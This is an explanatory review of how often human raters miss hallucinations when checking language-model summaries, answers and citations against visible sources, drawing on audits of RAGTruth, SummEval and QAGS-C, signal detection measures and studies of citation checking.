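# What human raters miss when checking a model's claims against evidence they can see

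## What does it mean to check a claim against visible evidence, and how are misses counted?

Language models summarise reports, answer questions from web pages and describe photographs. People who judge a model's output are called raters, and they often have to check whether its text agrees with the source document or picture. A grounded claim is a statement that a given source ought to support. A hallucination is content that the source contradicts or does not support.

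Take this passage:

> The footbridge at Harrow Lock opened in 1931. Engineers closed it in March 2019 after they found rust in two of its four cables. It reopened in June 2021, and about 900 people now cross it each day.

Suppose a model summarises the passage in three claims, that the bridge opened in 1931, that engineers closed it after finding rust in all four cables, and that the repairs cost the town £2 million. The passage supports the first claim. It contradicts the second, but a hurried reader could miss this because nearly every word of the claim appears in the text. The passage doesn't mention the cost of the repairs. The £2 million figure may well be right, and a local newspaper may have printed it, but the third claim still fails as a summary of this passage.

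Researchers classify claims in slightly different ways. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark each sentence of a model's answer as Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned or Supplementary, and counted both Contradicted and Not Mentioned as unfaithful. RAGTruth, an older collection of annotated model answers, separates conflict with the source from baseless information and grades each as evident or subtle, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Both schemes assess faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied source, rather than factuality, which is agreement with the world. A summary that accurately repeats an article's mistake is therefore counted as faithful.

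Checking a claim against visible evidence differs from two similar tasks: judging the claim from memory and searching for the evidence. A doctor who reads a chatbot's advice without a reference may miss an error only because they did not know the fact. A fact-checker who starts with a bare claim may miss an error because of a poor search. Many studies mix these three tasks. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people used their own online research to rate sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and they were right 75.1% of the time on average. That figure combines finding the right page with reading it properly, and the two can't be separated afterwards. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers judge chatbot answers to medical questions. The study asked the students and AI researchers to look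 up at least one source, while the professionals could rely on what they already knew.

What raters already know can affect their judgments even when the source is an image on the screen. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, told annotators to treat any factual claim they could not verify from the image as a hallucination. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, found that annotators had marked some correct identifications of places as hallucinations in the resulting data. A rater who recognises the city in a photograph is, in effect, working from different evidence than a rater who does not.

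### Who checks, and where the verdicts go

Crowd workers do much of this checking. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and paid them $12 an hour to check answers that a model had apparently extracted from science articles. Other projects train their annotators first. Chen and colleagues gave a pool of 18 annotators two rounds of training with feedback, and Mickus and colleagues hired mostly university students, who each worked through about 1,250 items in a month. For specialised material, companies pay for experience. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, used contractors to review computer code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each critique. Lawyers and biomedical researchers, who never signed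 up as raters, also use models to extract details from large collections of documents, and Irons and colleagues note that professional policies increasingly hold the user responsible for the accuracy of the output.

Some of these verdicts become training data. Developers use them to fit a reward model, which learns from ratings to score outputs, and then train another model to get high scores from it. That model can therefore be rewarded for a falsehood that the raters accepted. Other verdicts become the answer key of a benchmark, a fixed test on which researchers compare systems. If the raters missed an error, an automatic detector that correctly flags it is marked wrong. A lawyer's verdict on a draft goes straight into a decision, and no later stage averages out a mistake.

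Human judgement of this kind is also the starting point for research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too long, too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, set out two definitions of the term. Dario Amodei and colleagues in 2016 meant making effective use of limited human oversight during training, which is a problem of quantity. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, meant supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills, which is a problem of difficulty. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives both problems as reasons for the field. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can suggest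 merely covering many inputs. Bodkin and colleagues argue that quantity is the nearer danger, since the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it exceeds expert understanding. Proposed remedies include AI critics that point out flaws to a human judge, and debates between models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as an open problem how to keep oversight reliable when the humans involved make systematic errors.

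Checking a claim against visible evidence is the easiest case for human oversight. A rater can tell two cables from four without knowing anything about bridges. If people miss errors in such cases, lack of knowledge doesn't explain it, and there is little reason to expect them to do better when the evidence is missing or too hard for them to understand. This reasoning is strongest for short sources in ordinary language, because raters can have a source on the screen and still be unable to understand or absorb it all. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors who could see the whole program sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular software library. The longest source in Chen and colleagues' collection is 94,000 characters, too long to take in at a glance.

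### Counting the misses

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims about a set of documents, and 50 of them are wrong. A rater rejects 30 of the wrong claims and mistakenly rejects 45 of the correct ones.

| | Rater rejects | Rater accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 30 (hits) | 20 (misses) | 50 |
| Correct claims | 45 (false alarms) | 905 | 950 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, the share of claims that are wrong, is 5%. The hit rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The rater accepted the other 20 wrong claims, so the miss rate is 40%. The false-alarm rate, the share of correct claims that the rater rejected, is 45 out of 950, or 4.7%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 935 out of 1,000, or 93.5%. A rater who accepted all 1,000 claims without reading them would score 95%. The rarer errors are, the less missing them lowers accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't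 show how many of them a rater misses.

The error rate also depends on the denominator. Of the 925 claims this rater accepted, 20 are wrong, about 2.2%. Someone who wants to use the approved claims may care most about that figure, but anyone asking whether the rater works as a safeguard needs the 40% miss rate. Prevalence depends on the unit counted. In the question-answering part of RAGTruth, 29.6% of responses contain at least one hallucination, but the share of wrong sentences may be far lower, because a response can hold many correct sentences and a single bad one.

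Misses and false alarms trade off against each other. A nervous rater who rejects anything doubtful will miss little and reject a great deal of sound work. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions under uncertainty, separates this general readiness to reject from the ability to tell wrong claims from right ones. In the theory, each claim gives the rater some amount of apparent evidence of error. Wrong claims give more of it on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the rater rejects whatever exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out the two standard measures, which with a hit defined as a wrong claim rejected are:

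d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. A rater with a positive c needs a lot of evidence before rejecting a claim.

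For the rater in the table, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.047) about −1.67, which gives a d′ of 1.92 and a c of 0.71. A second rater with the same d′ but a neutral criterion of zero would catch about 42 of the 50 wrong claims, reducing the miss rate from 40% to 17%, but would also raise about 160 false alarms. Accuracy would fall to about 83%. Ranking the two by accuracy would therefore favor the first rater, who misses more than twice as many errors.

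How much evidence a rater should require before flagging a claim as wrong depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm would each do, and rarer errors justify requiring more. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies signal detection theory to tests of how well people work with AI, and describes over-reliance as letting too much through for the stakes. It points out that a test which scores only hits rewards the opposite fault, reflexive suspicion, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. Language models can also be too suspicious as reviewers. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested them on hardware designs written in code, and GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty designs but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones.

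The experiment by Irons and colleagues shows that groups with similar accuracy can have very different miss rates. Participants who could check answers against the full article were 85.7% accurate, and those who had an AI-written explanation instead were 80.8% accurate; accuracy did not differ significantly across the study's groups. But participants with the article accepted 71.5% of the answers, while those with the explanation accepted 86.5%. Since 30% of the answers were wrong on average, these figures imply that participants with the article accepted roughly a quarter of the wrong answers, and those with the explanation roughly six in ten.

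The formulas fail when a rater catches every error or raises no false alarms, because z of 0 or 1 is infinite. Such scores are common on short tests with few errors. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total each is divided by. They also advise estimating sensitivity over several test items. The correction can't make up for a lack of data. It gives the rater who blindly accepts all 1,000 claims a d′ of about 0.9, despite that rater having no skill, because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1.

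### How anyone knows which claims were wrong

Each of these rates depends on a gold label for every claim, which is the answer the researchers treat as correct. They get these labels in three main ways.

Researchers can plant the errors themselves, which leaves little doubt about what the rater should have caught. Irons and colleagues had a language model write "plausible but incorrect" answers about each article, and one of the researchers checked and edited them so that their format would not give them away. It is less clear whether planted errors resemble the ones models make unprompted, and the evidence is mixed. Mahmud's software reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones in the same designs. Chen and colleagues found that an automatic detector trained for the purpose had an F1 score (which combines errors caught with false alarms avoided) of 99.6% on hallucinations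 that a model had produced to order, but no more than about 67% on naturally occurring ones. McAleese and colleagues, however, paid contractors to hide subtle bugs and confirm that an AI critic sometimes overlooked each one, and those bugs were *harder* for people to find than the natural bugs in the comparison set. That set was biased, because it held only bugs that an earlier rater had already caught. A miss rate for planted errors therefore measures how well people catch those particular errors, and applying it to natural ones takes a further argument. Planting errors also leaves the rest of the text unchecked, so a supposedly clean answer may contain a natural error, and a rater who spots it will be counted as raising a false alarm.

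Another way is to have experts review existing labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) sampled 160 items from each of four datasets in which people had judged whether a text agreed with its source, and concluded that 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong. These errors include false alarms as well as misses. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had marked as consistent with their sources and found errors in 128. Like the 2.2% above, that is a share of accepted items, which does not by itself give a miss rate.

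A re-audit misses errors in items the experts don't review. Nahum and colleagues had two of the researchers serve as experts and review only the items on which a group of language models disagreed with the original label. Any error that both the original raters and the models overlooked was still counted as a correct label, so the true number of bad labels could be higher. Checking a random sample of the accepted claims makes it possible to estimate how many errors were missed. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes such a check of 100 accepted claims, 11 of them chosen because a judge had disputed them. Disputed claims were far rarer in the full set, so without reweighting, the estimate of missed errors would have been about three times too high.

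The easiest way to look for misses is to ask several people and see whether they agree. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators labelled the answers of 17 models, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ran from 0.94 to 0.98. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. These scores are good evidence that the two annotators applied the instructions in the same way. The paper also presents them as proof of high reliability, but two people who overlook the same error still agree. In a study by Chen and colleagues, a trained annotator working alone was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time.

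When errors are rare, raw agreement is nearly useless as a guide. Two independent raters like those in the table, each missing 40% of the wrong claims, would agree on 89% of the 1,000 claims, nearly always because both accepted the claim. Their kappa would be only about 0.2. Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in their medical data. Pairs of first-pass annotators agreed 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was about 0.15. All the annotators of a section agreed in 77% of cases, but they agreed that there was an error in only six of those sections, out of more than 1,300. Medical experts and fact-checkers then re-examined the sections where someone, or an AI judge, had raised a doubt. They found errors in most of these sections but disagreed with one another about which ones had them.

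## How often do people miss errors in summaries and answers drawn from a document?

I start with the human labels in *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) because later researchers have re-examined them. *RAGTruth* had six language models from 2023, including GPT-4, answer everyday questions from web passages, describe restaurants and bars from business records, and summarise news articles. The models produced 17,790 responses, and the sources averaged 381 words. The annotators came from a professional vendor, held degrees in English, communications or a related subject, and earned $25 an hour. They saw each source on a page with all six responses to it, and marked every span (stretch of words) that contradicted the source or had no basis in it. Two annotators worked independently on each response. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, and a third person reviewed the cases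 where their marks differed considerably.

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, has this formula:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

According to the final labels, 43.1% of responses contained at least one hallucination. Two people who each flagged 43.1% of responses at random would agree about 51% of the time, because both would flag 0.431² of them and both would pass 0.569². With observed agreement of 0.918, kappa is therefore about (0.918 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.83, so the annotators applied much the same standard.

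The score is a weaker measure of how many errors they found. Two annotators can agree that a response is flawed after each has found a different flaw, which is one reason agreement on spans is lower. An error that both annotators overlooked never reached the third reviewer, because only differences triggered a review. Niu and colleagues also made the task easier for the annotators by choosing questions about daily life, keeping three passages for each question and limiting the business records to a few fields.

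### What later reviewers found in the labels

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, rechecked 2,675 of the RAGTruth responses. A language model compared each response with its source and flagged 1,546 where its judgement differed from the original annotation. Two of the researchers reviewed these independently and settled their differences by discussion. They found 1.68 times as many flawed responses as the original annotators had, and 3.1 times as many hallucinated spans. They also found at least one error in 676 responses that the original annotators had left unmarked. If the new labels are right, the original annotators missed about 40% of the flawed responses and about two-thirds of the hallucinated spans.

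Some of these errors are obvious once someone points them out. In one source, an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and five crew, but the model wrote that it had affected 100 passengers and five crew. In another, a plaintiff was named Joe Doe, but the model called him John Doe.

There are reasons to treat the totals with caution. The paper gives 1,546 both as the number of cases the model flagged and as the number in which the new annotations differ from the old. If both figures are right, the reviewers changed something in every case the model flagged, which would be unusual because the model was only supposed to suggest candidates. An earlier re-annotation called RAGTruth++, which Yu and colleagues also used, raised the number of marked spans in 408 responses from 86 to 865. The count rose tenfold in that audit and threefold in the other, which suggests that it depends heavily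 on how strictly the reviewers read and how finely they divide the text, although the two audits covered different mixes of tasks.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) audited two older sets of news summaries in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* In QAGS-C, three annotators had judged each sentence of 235 summaries, and the majority verdict became the label. In SummEval, three experts had scored 1,600 summaries, and a summary counted as consistent with its article only if all three gave it full marks. The team checked every summary with GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two team members then re-examined all 41 cases in QAGS-C where at least one model disagreed with the label, and the first 100 of 242 such cases in SummEval.

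When both models reported a hallucination in a summary that the original annotators had passed, the reviewers agreed with the models in 9 of 10 cases in QAGS-C and in all 34 cases in SummEval. Three experts had passed each of those 34 summaries. The reviewers agreed less often when the models passed summaries that the annotators had rejected, in 6 of 11 cases in QAGS-C and 21 of 29 in SummEval. But the reviewers could see the original label and the models' written reasons, and a well-argued reason may have persuaded them to count an error they would not otherwise have counted.

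Nahum and colleagues avoided that problem in their audit of four datasets. Two researchers served as experts and judged the items in random order, without seeing the original labels or the models' verdicts. The original labels were wrong for 21.2% of dialogue replies, 16.9% of news summaries, 8.1% of claims checked against Wikipedia sentences and 6.2% of paraphrases. About 58% of these mistakes were false alarms, in which a consistent text had been labeled inconsistent. For example, one source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, but the original label rejected the reply "She is the nominee in 2016." The misses included a pair of short sentences in which the paraphrase turned a man's twin, Charles, into his "twin father".

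It is possible to work out from the counts in these papers what share of the flawed items the original labels had let through.

| Labels audited | Sample | Items people re-examined | Labels changed | Flawed items the original labels had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four consistency datasets (Nahum and colleagues) | 640 | 222 | 13% | about 9% |
| QAGS-C (Atasoy and colleagues) | 235 | 41 | 9% | about 12% |
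| SummEval (Atasoy and colleagues) | 1,600 | 100 | about 12% | about 36% |
| RAGTruth responses (Yu and colleagues) | 2,675 | 1,546 | at least 25% | about 40% |

The SummEval row is based on the assumption that mistakes were as common among the conflicts nobody re-examined as among the first 100. If those 100 contained every mistake in the dataset, the last figure would be 17% instead of 36%.

These are error rates for finished labels, after voting or a third review, and an individual annotator probably missed more. They also leave out errors that both the annotators and the models missed, but RAGTruth may not have many of those. Yu and colleagues checked 70 of the responses that their model had not flagged and found the labels more than 98% accurate. The rates seem at least as likely to be too high as too low, because reviewers who know that a model has flagged a problem will tend to look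 for that problem. Atasoy and colleagues noticed that their reviewers tended to call a summary hallucinated whenever there was some sign of inconsistency. The blind audit has the lowest figure in the last column, but it also had the shortest texts, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from blinding. The range, from about a tenth to two-fifths, is at least compatible with the experiment by Irons and colleagues, in which people checking planted errors against full science articles accepted roughly a quarter of them.

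The experts in Nahum and colleagues' study overlooked things too. They knew the task and had read the guidelines closely, yet they agreed on only 75.7% of the 222 items they reviewed before discussion, and on 93.2% after it. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went from consistent to inconsistent, because one expert had found a problem that the other had missed.

Untrained people did far worse. Nahum and colleagues also gave 400 of the items to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, with three workers judging each item. The researchers read every submission and rejected 1,163, nearly half, for reasons such as copied text in place of an explanation. Among the submissions they kept, kappa was still only 0.07. Of the items that all three workers called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent. These workers had to meet only minimal entry requirements, and those who completed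 more items tended to be more accurate, so the result is weak evidence about selected and trained crowd workers.

### Why length makes checking harder

Even if a rater's skill never declines, a longer summary is more likely to contain an error they missed. The rater in the earlier worked example missed 20 errors in 1,000 claims, or 2% of the claims. At that rate, and if the missed errors occur independently, a summary of three claims has about a 6% chance of containing at least one, and a summary of thirty claims about a 45% chance.

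Marking whole responses as good or bad can hide missed errors. A rater who misses 40% of errors will reject 94% of responses that contain three, because finding one is enough. Raters may therefore appear more accurate on longer responses with more errors, even though they miss more errors in total. The RAGTruth audit fits this pattern, since the original annotators missed a larger share of the erroneous spans than of the responses containing them.

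A longer source also makes it harder to confirm that a claim is unsupported. The rater can accept a supported claim on reaching the sentence that supports it, but has to read the entire source to be sure that a claim has no support. In the passage about the footbridge at Harrow Lock, that means reading three sentences to establish that none mentions the cost of the repairs. The longest source in the collection by Chen and colleagues would take about an hour to read. A rater who gives up early has to guess, and can easily accept a plausible claim on the right subject.

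Some claims also depend on several passages. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented subscription policy. One sentence restricts a promotional extension to the free-trial plan, another restricts it to new users who have verified their identity, and a later one allows eligible users one extension of seven days. An answer stating that verified new users can extend the free trial once, by a week, is correct, but no single sentence establishes it. A rater who checks one passage at a time would wrongly mark it as unsupported. Checking this way can also miss an error when one passage supports a claim but another, pages later, adds an exception that makes it false. To catch that error, the rater has to keep reading after finding what seems to be proof.

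There is less direct evidence than argument that people miss more errors when the source is long. Chen and colleagues conjecture that long sources made the work harder for their trained annotators, but they did not break down human accuracy by length. They did so for six automatic detectors, all of which did worse when the source exceeded 5,000 characters. The F1 score of a language model acting as judge fell from 0.72 on medium-length sources to 0.62 on long ones, and that of a specially trained model fell from 0.70 to 0.50. These scores depend on human labels, though, so mistakes in the labels for long documents could account for part of the drop.

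RAGTruth has the same problem. Its annotators marked an average of 0.29 hallucinations per summary for the shortest third of news articles and 0.44 for the longest third. If they overlooked more errors in long articles, the true increase is steeper. For answers to everyday questions, the average stayed at about 0.5 regardless of source length, but even the longest of those sources were only about 400 words after Niu and colleagues excluded the extremes. Factors other than length also matter. The dataset with the most label errors in Nahum and colleagues' audit consisted of dialogue replies, each based on a short piece of Wikipedia.

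Dividing a text into small units should help raters catch errors, because they then have to judge every claim instead of forming a general impression. QAGS-C and SummEval offer a comparison. Their articles are similar in length, averaging 383 and 359 words, but the QAGS-C annotators judged one sentence at a time, while the SummEval experts scored whole summaries and also rated their coherence, fluency and relevance. The labels missed about 12% of the flawed summaries in QAGS-C and perhaps 36% in SummEval. The comparison is very rough, because more than half of the QAGS-C summaries were flawed, against fewer than a fifth in SummEval, and different people did the work under different rules.

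Yu and colleagues ran a cleaner test, though on a model rather than people. They had GPT-4o mini check RAGTruth++ answers either by splitting each answer into claims and testing them separately, or by reading everything at once and listing the faulty spans. Splitting raised the F1 score for deciding whether an answer was flawed only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.78, but raised the score for locating the flaws from 0.08 to 0.40. Checking against the full source also helped. The model caught 65.5% of the flawed answers when it was given only sections of the source, and 71.8% when it also rechecked each claim against the full text.

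### Short answers with a reference to hand

People can agree almost perfectly on some checking tasks. The two annotators in *Halluscoring 2026* labelled 14,059 answers to 827 Arabic questions on subjects such as health, finance, religion and geography. Their kappa scores ranged from 0.94 to 0.98, which would mean that they gave the same verdict on 97% to 99% of a model's answers if half of those answers were hallucinated.

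The annotators had a verified answer to each question and the evidence for it, so they didn't have to search for either. One question was what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. According to the reference, he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945. A model answered "In the year 1945", and the correct label is hallucinated because the answer accepts the wrong university. The reference gives the correct university and the date in a single line, but a rater with only a biography could easily find the date, see that it matched and accept the answer.

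Errors are also harder to miss in a short answer. Two annotators can overlook the same mistake in a news summary if both skim the same clause, but with a one-line answer next to a one-line reference, both would have to misread the text they were comparing. High agreement is therefore better evidence of accuracy here than in RAGTruth.

The instructions also removed some hard cases. If a model gave a wrong answer but expressed doubt, annotators recorded an ordinary error, not a hallucination. Annotators agreed less when the questions they had to answer were more detailed. In a companion set of 4,000 Arabic questions that domain experts had verified, kappa was 0.92 on whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 on the hallucination's broad type and 0.80 on its detailed type.

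### Did the rater miss it, or apply a different rule?

If a rater accepts a statement that is true but appears nowhere in the source, whether this counts as a miss depends on the instructions. Niu and colleagues told their annotators to mark such statements, for instance a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when its record doesn't mention payment. They reasoned that models often get such details wrong, and that a system built to answer from supplied documents should keep to those documents. They also added a tag for spans that might be true, so that other researchers could exclude them. Another tag covered statements based on blank fields in the business records, which models often treat as a "no". The annotators marked these statements as baseless.

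Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, turned the distinction between faithfulness and factuality into two formal rules. For an answer made up of separate claims and a reference R:

- Under **reference faithfulness**, the answer is hallucinated if R fails to support at least one claim.
- Under **factual correctness**, the answer is hallucinated if at least one claim contradicts R, or is a specific claim (a name, date or number, say) that is false.

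For example, if the question is when the Harrow Lock footbridge opened and the whole reference is "1931", the answer "1931" passes both the faithfulness rule and the correctness rule, and "1934" fails both. "1931, with six cables" also fails both, because the bridge has four. "1931, with four cables" passes the correctness rule because the extra detail is true, but it fails the faithfulness rule because the reference doesn't contain that detail.

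Raters can be marked wrong simply because they and the answer key follow different rules. If the rater judges by correctness and the key by faithfulness, the rater is charged with a miss for every true statement they accept that isn't in the document. If the rules are reversed, rejecting such a statement counts as a false alarm. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on automatic judges, using 900 answers that a person had labelled for factual correctness. When they changed a judge's instructions from the faithfulness rule to the correctness rule, its agreement with the human labels improved in most cases, and false alarms made up a smaller share of its errors. They criticize the faithfulness rule only for tests of general knowledge with short reference answers, and accept that it is often the right standard for summaries and for answers drawn from documents.

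Correctness also seems to be harder to check consistently. A second annotator labelled 300 of the 900 answers, and kappa was 0.81, well below the scores in Halluscoring, even though these answers also came with short references. The annotators could consult outside sources when the reference did not settle a detail, so having a reference did not always remove the need to search.

Some cases remain unclear under any rule. *FaithBench* (2024) deliberately uses difficult summaries, written by ten models. Its 75 articles were ones whose summaries had often divided automatic detectors, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). Annotators labelled a hallucination "unwanted" if the article contradicted or failed to support it, "benign" if it was absent from the article but supported by general knowledge, and "questionable" if they could not tell which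 it was. Their agreement on the benign and questionable labels was low. A single miss rate for such summaries would therefore depend partly on how the researchers defined an error.

However, most of the disagreement between the two experts in Nahum and colleagues' study did not come from different definitions of an inconsistency. Discussion resolved nearly three-quarters of their disagreements, usually because one expert showed the other a problem in the text. If they had defined inconsistency differently, many of those disagreements would have remained.

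The RAGTruth audit is harder to judge, because reasonable people can differ over when an inference goes too far. Of the 3,540 spans that Yu and colleagues added, they classed 1,367 as generalisations that went beyond the source and 621 as inferences stated as fact. In one case, the source tentatively discussed whether a fraternity could sue a magazine for defamation, and the model stated firm conclusions. The original instructions did explicitly cover inferred details, under a category for subtle additions, so many of these spans are misses even by the first annotators' own rule.

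Another 900 of the added spans were inconsistencies of number or logic, like the 100 passengers, and these are much less open to dispute. The annotators had originally marked about 1,700 spans in the same responses. Even if those 900 were the only real errors among the additions, the annotators would have missed about a third of the total.

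## Do people notice when a citation does not support the claim?

The annotators who labelled RAGTruth had each source open in front of them. A citation in a chatbot's answer is only a link, so checking it takes more work. The reader has to open the source, find the relevant passage, compare its wording with the claim, and judge whether the passage supports the whole claim.

An error can get past the reader at any of these steps. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) examines deep research reports, which are long, cited reviews that an AI system writes after searching the web. According to one report, a 2024 trial called PILLAR found that 75% of US participants preferred an injected HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The report cited a press release that doesn't mention the trial, which a reader could have discovered by searching it for the name. Another report gave a correlation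 of 0.798 between students' engagement and positive emotions such as hope. The cited study contains that figure, but for positive and negative emotions together, so a reader who searched for the number would find it and might stop checking.

A claim can be wrong even when its wording matches the cited source. A third report cited a paper for the statement that some researchers have proposed training reward models to evaluate long texts. The statement appears in the cited paper, which attributes it to an earlier one, but the earlier researchers used existing language models as judges and did not train a reward model. Someone who checked only the cited paper would correctly accept the claim under the faithfulness rule.

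### How often people open the source

The largest count comes from ordinary web searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary with links that Google's AI writes above the search results. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview. They ended their browsing session on the results page in 26% of visits with an overview and 16% without one.

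The 1% figure is probably a little low, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three links in each overview. They also collected the overviews in April, after the searches, so some links may have changed. More importantly, these people were not raters, and someone who looks up an actor's age has little reason to check the source.

Even people who have a reason to check open few sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references had the highest rates of hovering, about 22%, and clicking, about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with less accurate references. The sample was very small, and mouse movements don't show whether a student already knew the answer,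 such as why leaves change colour in autumn, or read a source's name without hovering over it.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found a similarly low rate of checking in a larger experiment. Participants checked the citations of 193 out of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations (42%) checked at least once. The researchers counted hovering over a citation long enough to reveal its web address as checking, so participants must have read the sources even less often.

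### How citations affect trust when few people check them

Ding and colleagues tested whether citations make people trust an answer more. They recruited 303 people through Prolific in March 2024, and each person asked ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered each question in at most three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see no citations, one citation or five, and the citations were either relevant or random. Relevant ones were the top Google results for the answer's text, and random ones came from other participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

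| Citations shown | Answers rated | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,064 | 7.73 |
| One | 959 | 8.10 |
| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 |

Citations raised trust by about 0.4 points, less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one.

Ding and colleagues also report that random citations raised trust, but their statistical evidence for this is thin. In a regression that adjusts for age, education and other characteristics, citations add 0.394 points, but random ones subtract 0.268 from that. This puts random citations 0.126 points above no citations, a difference the researchers did not test. Their one direct comparison included only answers whose random citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant.

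The study's design is a better reason to believe the claim. Each citation appeared as a bracketed number, and participants saw the web address only if they hovered over it. On the nine in ten answers that nobody checked, relevant and random citations looked the same, so random citations should have added as much trust as relevant ones.

By the same reasoning, it is hard to see how relevance could have caused the 0.268-point gap in trust between relevant and random citations. If the whole gap came from the tenth of answers that people checked, relevance would have had to change trust in those answers by nearly three points. Ding and colleagues also found no significant drop in trust after people checked an irrelevant address, which weakens the explanation that one such check made them distrust the chatbot from then on. Chance is a plausible explanation. The published analysis treats all 3,040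 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. If one person's ratings correlated at 0.3, the true standard errors would be nearly twice as large as those reported. The gap between relevant and random citations would then not be significant, though the overall effect of citations still would be.

People who checked citations also trusted the answers less. The experiment can't establish why, because participants chose whether to check. Ding and colleagues favour the explanation that people check what they already doubt, but checking may also create doubt, or some topics may make people both check more and trust less. High trust in an answer with a random citation does not amount to a miss as defined earlier, because the researchers changed only the links, and GPT-4's answer may well have been correct.

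*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a large-scale experiment on AI search engines in which links and citations increased trust even when they were incorrect or invented. The two experiments found effects in the same direction, but trust is a feeling about an answer and may not change what a person does with it.

Votes come closer to behaviour. Search Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous AI systems that can search the web, and vote for the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 of these votes with a model of this form:

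P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + βx))

Here s is the difference in strength between the two AI systems, x is the normalised difference in some feature of their answers, and β is the weight of that feature. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, so between two equally strong systems, an answer one normalised unit ahead in citations would win about 55% of the time.

Miroyan and colleagues then had a language model compare claims with the pages cited for them in roughly 800 conversations. The coefficient (β) for winning was 0.285 for citations that supported their claims and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Either would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. If voters had noticed which citations failed to support the text, the two coefficients should have differed more. However, the analysis is correlational, and voters judged whole answers without being told to check the sources.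 Longer answers also won more often, and they have room for more citations.

Researchers who judge answers about science seem to prefer fewer citations but more diverse sources. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points *less* likely to win, while an answer with one standard deviation more diversity among its cited sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. The diversity measure depends on how evenly the citations are spread over different sources. Four citations to four papers score the same as eight spread evenly over those four papers, so the result may mean only that researchers dislike seeing the same papers cited repeatedly. That is compatible with Search Arena voters preferring answers with more sources.

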